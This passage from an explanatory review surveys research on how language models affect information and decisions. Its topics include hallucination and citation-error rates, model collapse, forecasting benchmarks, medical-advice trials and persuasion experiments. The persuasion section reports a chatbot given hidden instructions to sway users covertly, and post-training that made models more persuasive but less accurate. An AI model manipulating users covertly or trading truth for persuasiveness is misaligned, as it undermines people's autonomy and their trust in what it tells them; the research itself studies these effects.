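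Mor Naaman, a co-author of the studies on opinion and on Indian writers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, a habit this result supports. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes another approach, varying the source of ideas. A model can write as many different characters, so a tool could give different users different collaborators instead of the same default assistant.

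These remedies may not work equally well everywhere. The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found more uniform output only in some settings. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that most studies have tested just a few fixed combinations of model, task and users. More suggestions from the same model may not help much, since Doshi and Hauser's writers produced more similar stories even when they could choose from five ideas.

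## Studies of effects on information

People who never use a language model can still encounter its mistakes, because writers publish text they wrote with a model's help and search engines show model-written answers above their results. The harm depends on how often the models are wrong and how many of their errors people catch.

A model's answer can be false for several reasons. In a failure of recall, the model fills a gap in what it learned from its training text with something plausible. In a failure of retrieval, its search returns an outdated or irrelevant page, or nothing. The model can also find the right page but attribute to it a claim it doesn't contain. The mathematical theory of hallucination mainly concerns failures of recall.

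### Error rates with and without search

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, shows how much a "hallucination rate" depends on its definition. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result, with 79 percent of questions right and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore got about 12 percent of the questions wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 9 percent. But Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't right, so Fable's rate is about 12/21, or 57 percent.

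Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, both 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8 percent, but it is so small that it must get its low rate mostly by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

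*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without search on questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models were told to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model, GPT-5-mini, looked up the sources and judged a claim false if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. For programming, it judged whole responses instead. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60 percent of the time without search and 30 percent with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking's failure rate was 54 percent without search and 38 percent with it.

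The table separates the two kinds of failure for the questions about research papers, in percent of claims.

| Model | Wrong reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed most of the wrong references, so most of them were probably failures of recall. It removed far fewer of the errors about what the sources say, partly because the models couldn't open many of the papers, which were PDF files. A different training objective wouldn't fix that fault in the tools. The results for content in the second column are also less certain than those for references in the first, because GPT-5-mini agreed with human judges on 97 percent of references but only 88 percent of content in a check of about 120 claims.

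Two other results from the study fit what we know about text prediction. Between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, as expected of a system that continues from its own earlier output. In a separate set of short questions, models were more likely to express ignorance about invented papers and artworks than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training text contains just enough about obscure works to prompt a guess.

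### Tests and ordinary use

Error rates in ordinary use are far lower. Aigazine reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8 percent of its claims were wrong and 5.8 percent of its responses contained a major error. The two figures are compatible because a response contains many claims. If a response contains seven claims, each with an independent 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5 percent.

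The same model can be wrong in about 1 percent of its claims or in half of them, depending on what it is asked. Fan and colleagues chose subjects that the web covers thinly and demanded detail with citations, while most people ask about better-documented things. OpenAI's tests can also be unrepresentative. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor in conversations where users had flagged a mistake, and warns that error rates in such conversations are much higher than in normal use.

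A model's willingness to answer also affects how it scores on factual questions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on such questions without search, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though it would have scored higher if only right answers were counted.

Some kinds of error have not become rarer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models about 40,000 times each on programming requests and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the software packages the models named did not exist. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.6 percent. Attackers can exploit these errors by publishing malicious software under a name that models tend to invent. The five models included small and older ones, so the strongest current models may do better.

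### News answers

The largest audit of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. For the audit, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

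They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. In 31 percent, the sourcing was seriously flawed, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 percent. The 45 percent includes accurate answers with misleading attributions, so it is not a hallucination rate.

Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35 percent, assuming all four gave the same number of answers. All four rely on models that began as text predictors, so the gap more likely reflects how each product finds and credits its sources. The inaccuracies are harder to trace because the published categories don't separate errors caused by old training text from those caused by old search results. Either could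 lead an assistant to name a former minister as the current one.

The EBU found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, though it says the two sets of results can't be compared directly. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, although the products they describe have since changed (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then, 10 percent of respondents to a large international survey used chatbots for news. Few readers are likely to catch the errors, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026).

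### Summaries above the search results

Google shows AI Overviews, which are short generated answers, to people who searched without choosing to use a chatbot. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Google sometimes shows an overview together with a Featured Snippet, a passage taken from a single web page. When both appeared, the two were inconsistent in 33 percent of cases. This figure doesn't show which one was wrong, and a parent who reads both has no easy way to decide. Most of the overviews also lacked basic medical safeguards.

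An overview can repeat its sources faithfully and still be wrong because the sources are wrong. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) therefore measures faithfulness to sources and correctness separately for medical questions. A classifier checks whether each statement follows from the cited pages, and GPT-4.1 grades the whole answer against criteria written by physicians. Unsupported statements are the model's errors, but a false statement that the cited pages support suggests a problem with the choice of sources.

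AI Overviews could also reduce the supply of good sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that at least half of the pages cited in the overviews carry display advertising. If readers stop at the summary, those sites lose advertising income that pays for the text being summarized. This figure indicates how many sites could lose income but doesn't measure their losses.

### Invented references

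References are easier to check than most claims, because a checker only has to find out whether the cited paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only failures above that rate.

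By August 2025, the excess was 0.2 to 0.4 percent of references in three of the collections and 1.9 percent in SSRN, which hosts mainly social science papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in the four collections contained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers and were more common in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of a language model.

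A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues also found a steep rise, but its numbers are much lower than those of Zhao and colleagues. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the study identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference had risen in every collection by at least 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50. Their estimate of the excess can include cases that nobody could prove individually, but it could also include other changes in what people cite.

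Smaller studies have checked references by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. One of these references gave a real title and the right venue, but none of the listed authors had written the paper. Zhao and colleagues' method would miss this error because it checks only titles. Even specialists in language models are affected. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025.

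When an invented reference named real researchers, they had published 69 percent more papers than researchers named in comparable real references. A text predictor would tend to produce this bias, because names that appear often in reference lists are more probable continuations, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test the cause. But an invented reference reaches a journal only if people let it through. In experiments, between 20 and 91 percent of the references that models supplied were invented, far more than in finished papers. Later checks miss most of the invented references that remain. An estimated 79 percent got past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint site, and 85 percent of those in a sample of biology preprints remained in the journal version.

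There are counts of AI errors in court filings but no comparable rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held several hundred cases by the end of 2025, but it covers only errors that a court noticed. Search may not be enough to prevent these errors. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, 36 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims failed with search, compared with 34 percent without it.

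### Model collapse

Generated text also ends up in the training text of later models. Suppose that 100 articles discuss the cause of a disease, and one of them gives an unusual explanation. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new articles, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them contains the unusual explanation is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the explanation is missing from the second model's training data, and the model can't reproduce it. The chance that the explanation has disappeared is about 53 percent after two rounds and more than 80 percent after ten. An explanation found in 30 of the 100 articles has almost no chance of disappearing in the first round.

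In this example, drawing a limited sample and discarding the original removes rare explanations, even though no model is biased against them. The same loss would therefore affect any method of density estimation. Rare cases would disappear faster if the models favoured their most probable outputs, as many do after post-training.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) named this effect model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the output of the last. The text got worse with each generation, and by the ninth a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10 percent of the original articles in every round, the damage was minor.

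Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people don't delete the old web whenever new text appears. They trained small models on children's stories, and either replaced the stories with generated ones in each round or added the generated ones to the pile. Replacing them made the loss rise, and adding to them did not. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the error after n rounds of replacement is n times the original error, while with accumulation it is

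1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original, which never exceeds about 1.64. In the example of the disease, the article with the unusual explanation would always remain in the collection, though it would make up a shrinking share if the models failed to repeat it.

Tests closer to real pretraining give mixed results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third model-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch did worse, in a way that resembled collapse. These experiments covered only one generation, and the researchers knew which text was synthetic, which gave them more control than developers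 have over AI-assisted pages they unknowingly collect from the web.

OpenAI's newer base models are still getting better at predicting held-out code, so there is no sign of a general collapse. But the average loss could keep improving even if many rare facts were disappearing.

### A narrower range of claims

Information can also become less varied while remaining accurate. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics related to 12 countries, using 200 phrasings taken from real chats. They split the answers into individual claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Nearly all the models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search did. Newer models tended to produce more varied claims, but larger models tended to produce less varied ones.

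Giving the models retrieved documents widened the range, though the benefit differed between countries. Some of the narrowness therefore comes from answering from memory and can be reduced without retraining. The study doesn't separate the effects of next-token prediction from those of post-training, but post-training is the more likely cause of some of the narrowing. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that instruction tuning makes models better at predicting consensus views and worse at representing disagreement, and that models can answer survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation.

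The same narrowing may affect which research people read. Zhao and colleagues found that, in papers containing invented references, the real references also favoured prominent authors more than the references in similar papers did. They didn't establish that models had suggested the real references. If models did suggest them, checking that every citation exists would not correct the bias.

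## Studies of effects on decisions

A model that forecasts events well could help people make decisions, since a good decision depends partly on knowing what is likely to happen. But people also have to give the model the relevant information and judge how far to trust its answer. Forecasting tests leave out these steps, so a model can do well on them and still be of little help.

### Forecasting events

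Predicting the next token in a news article is a different task from predicting the news. To test forecasting, researchers ask models for the probabilities of future events and score the answers once the outcomes are known. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, use the Brier score:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. If the true chance is 80 percent, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 100 percent would average 0.20, and a forecast of 50 percent would always score 0.25. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability.

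ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Lower scores are better, and in 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 while the superforecasters scored 0.081 (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts.

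The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them to make this comparison. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that they worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also asks whether the models merely copy other forecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the current market price with the question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

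In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested this on 527 sets of forecasts. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price supplied with each question. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench also runs its own simpler models with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50 percent scores about 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the people who set the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so being able to copy them gave the models no advantage over the superforecasters.

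The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions, and the systems can't see the professionals' answers. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. In four tournaments in 2024 and 2025, the AI team scored between −8.9 and −20.0. In spring 2026, it scored −1.25 on 99 questions, and Metaculus could not rule out that the teams were equally good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

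These contests measure complete forecasting systems, including their search tools, post-training and ways of combining answers. None compares models that differ only in how they learned to predict text, so the contests can't show how much of the improvement comes from better next-token prediction.

An accurate probability may also be of limited use to someone who has to act. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, points out that decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters at least as good as top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge. These estimate, for example, how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Choosing between two options requires such forecasts because it means comparing what would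 happen under each.

### Predicting what people will choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur to predict people's decisions. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychological experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich, where Binz works, the records contain more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. Each record gives the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. The model predicts each choice as the next token. The researchers used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but applied it only to the tokens that recorded a human choice.

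Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also did better than the Llama model it started from. Both models learned by next-token prediction, so that improvement comes from the records of human choices, not from a different training objective.

Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts the predictive results but disputes this claim. The critics mainly argue that a model can match people's choices without choosing the way people do. Critics quoted by Science (2025) noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and give superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them, so a good fit is weak evidence about minds.

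Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the experiments' instructions with ones that contradicted the task. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, and Liu and Ding took this as a sign that it doesn't understand instructions. But the altered prompts still contained the participant's earlier choices, as a table in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shows. Those choices were evidence of what the person was doing, so a good predictor would give them more weight than the new instruction. The test shows that Centaur can predict choices without following the instructions, but it doesn't establish that Centaur can't understand them.

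*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a more serious problem: Centaur's behaviour departed systematically from people's when it played through whole experiments using its own earlier choices. In the usual test, it predicts each choice from the participant's real earlier choices, as in teacher forcing. When it uses its own choices instead, its early errors affect everything that follows, as they do when a model writes text.

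Centaur may help researchers find explanations of human choices even though it doesn't explain them itself. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed 50 experiments and used Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each. They developed theories of the simulated choices, and some of these theories also held for people in ten real experiments.

A model that predicts people's choices well also predicts their bad choices. To improve a decision, an adviser has to know what the person should do, or at least what would serve their aims, and communicate it to them.

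### When good answers don't reach the patient

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. They gave descriptions of symptoms to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

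When the researchers gave the models the case descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than people who used other sources.

Much of the models' knowledge did not help participants in conversation. Participants often left out important symptoms, and when a model did mention the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. Small changes in wording could also greatly change the models' advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

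Bean and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so they could measure the effect of giving people a finished product, but they did not vary how the models were trained. Still, the models already recognized the conditions 95 percent of the time, so better medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap. A model that asked about missing symptoms might have helped more. Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward a model for finding out what its user has left out, but post-training can.

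### Knowing when to trust an answer

People also need to recognize when a model is likely to be wrong. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants models' answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

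When the researchers rewrote the explanations so that their wording matched the probability the model had given its answer, people's confidence in the answers became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Information from the models' predictions therefore improved human judgement, but only after someone had put it into words. The models had all gone through post-training, so the experiment shows how the wording of finished models affects people, but not whether the models' usual confident tone comes from the training text or from later training.

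Help from a language model can also improve people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast real events with help from a chatbot. Those who used a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to help with forecasting were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group that used a weaker model, which gave no numerical forecasts. Even an assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates improved accuracy, so the benefit may come partly from having any numerical forecast to consider, or from thinking the question through in conversation. The comparison changed both the underlying model and its instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of predictive training.

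Moral advice is harder to evaluate because people disagree about the right answer, but an adviser's answer should at least not depend on irrelevant wording. Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so asking whether to do something and asking whether to refrain from it could produce opposite advice. The models also favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, they were more altruistic than people.

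Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots. The results suggested that the biases likely came from this fine-tuning rather than from next-token prediction on ordinary text. This was the only one of these advice studies to address training directly. The researchers recorded what the models advised but didn't measure whether people followed the advice.

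### Persuading people on purpose

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and skilled human persuaders could change people's political views. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

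The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, the models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

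The models' main advantage seems to be the amount they can write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and conditions with more claims generally produced larger shifts in opinion. But the limit changed the number of claims, the length and the speed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

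Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a political issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion instead. They built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they gave some users a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others kept the unmodified chatbot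 for another eight weeks, after which some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers converted the answers into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive attitude scale, the covert argument had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

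One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Its arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in conversations that mentioned it, compared with 212 words in the open chat. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to bring up basic income saw more of its arguments but weren't more persuaded.

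The difference between 1 and 21 points may exaggerate the long-run advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people who had reached a suitable topic in the day before the survey, though this group wasn't chosen at random.

Biased writing suggestions moved opinions about as much as the open conversation did, but everyone in those experiments was writing about the issue in question. How often users encounter an argument may therefore matter as much as how persuasive it is. Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the provider, because users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

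Persuasion can also help people. A review that Velez and colleagues cite found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

### Larger models or more post-training

The contests with debaters and the covert experiment used finished products instructed to persuade, so they don't show where the ability came from. An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), provides better evidence on this question. It tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in the UK. A tenfold increase in the computation used for pretraining was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in persuasion. The researchers gave many of the open models the same fine-tuning for conversation so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort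 this estimate.

More pretraining seems to make models more persuasive, though the study didn't compare next-token prediction with any other objective. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the study's estimate implies for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI hasn't published how the versions differ, but post-training is the most likely explanation.

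The researchers also did their own post-training to make models more persuasive. In one method, they trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. Post-training raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to persuade raised it by as much as 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.
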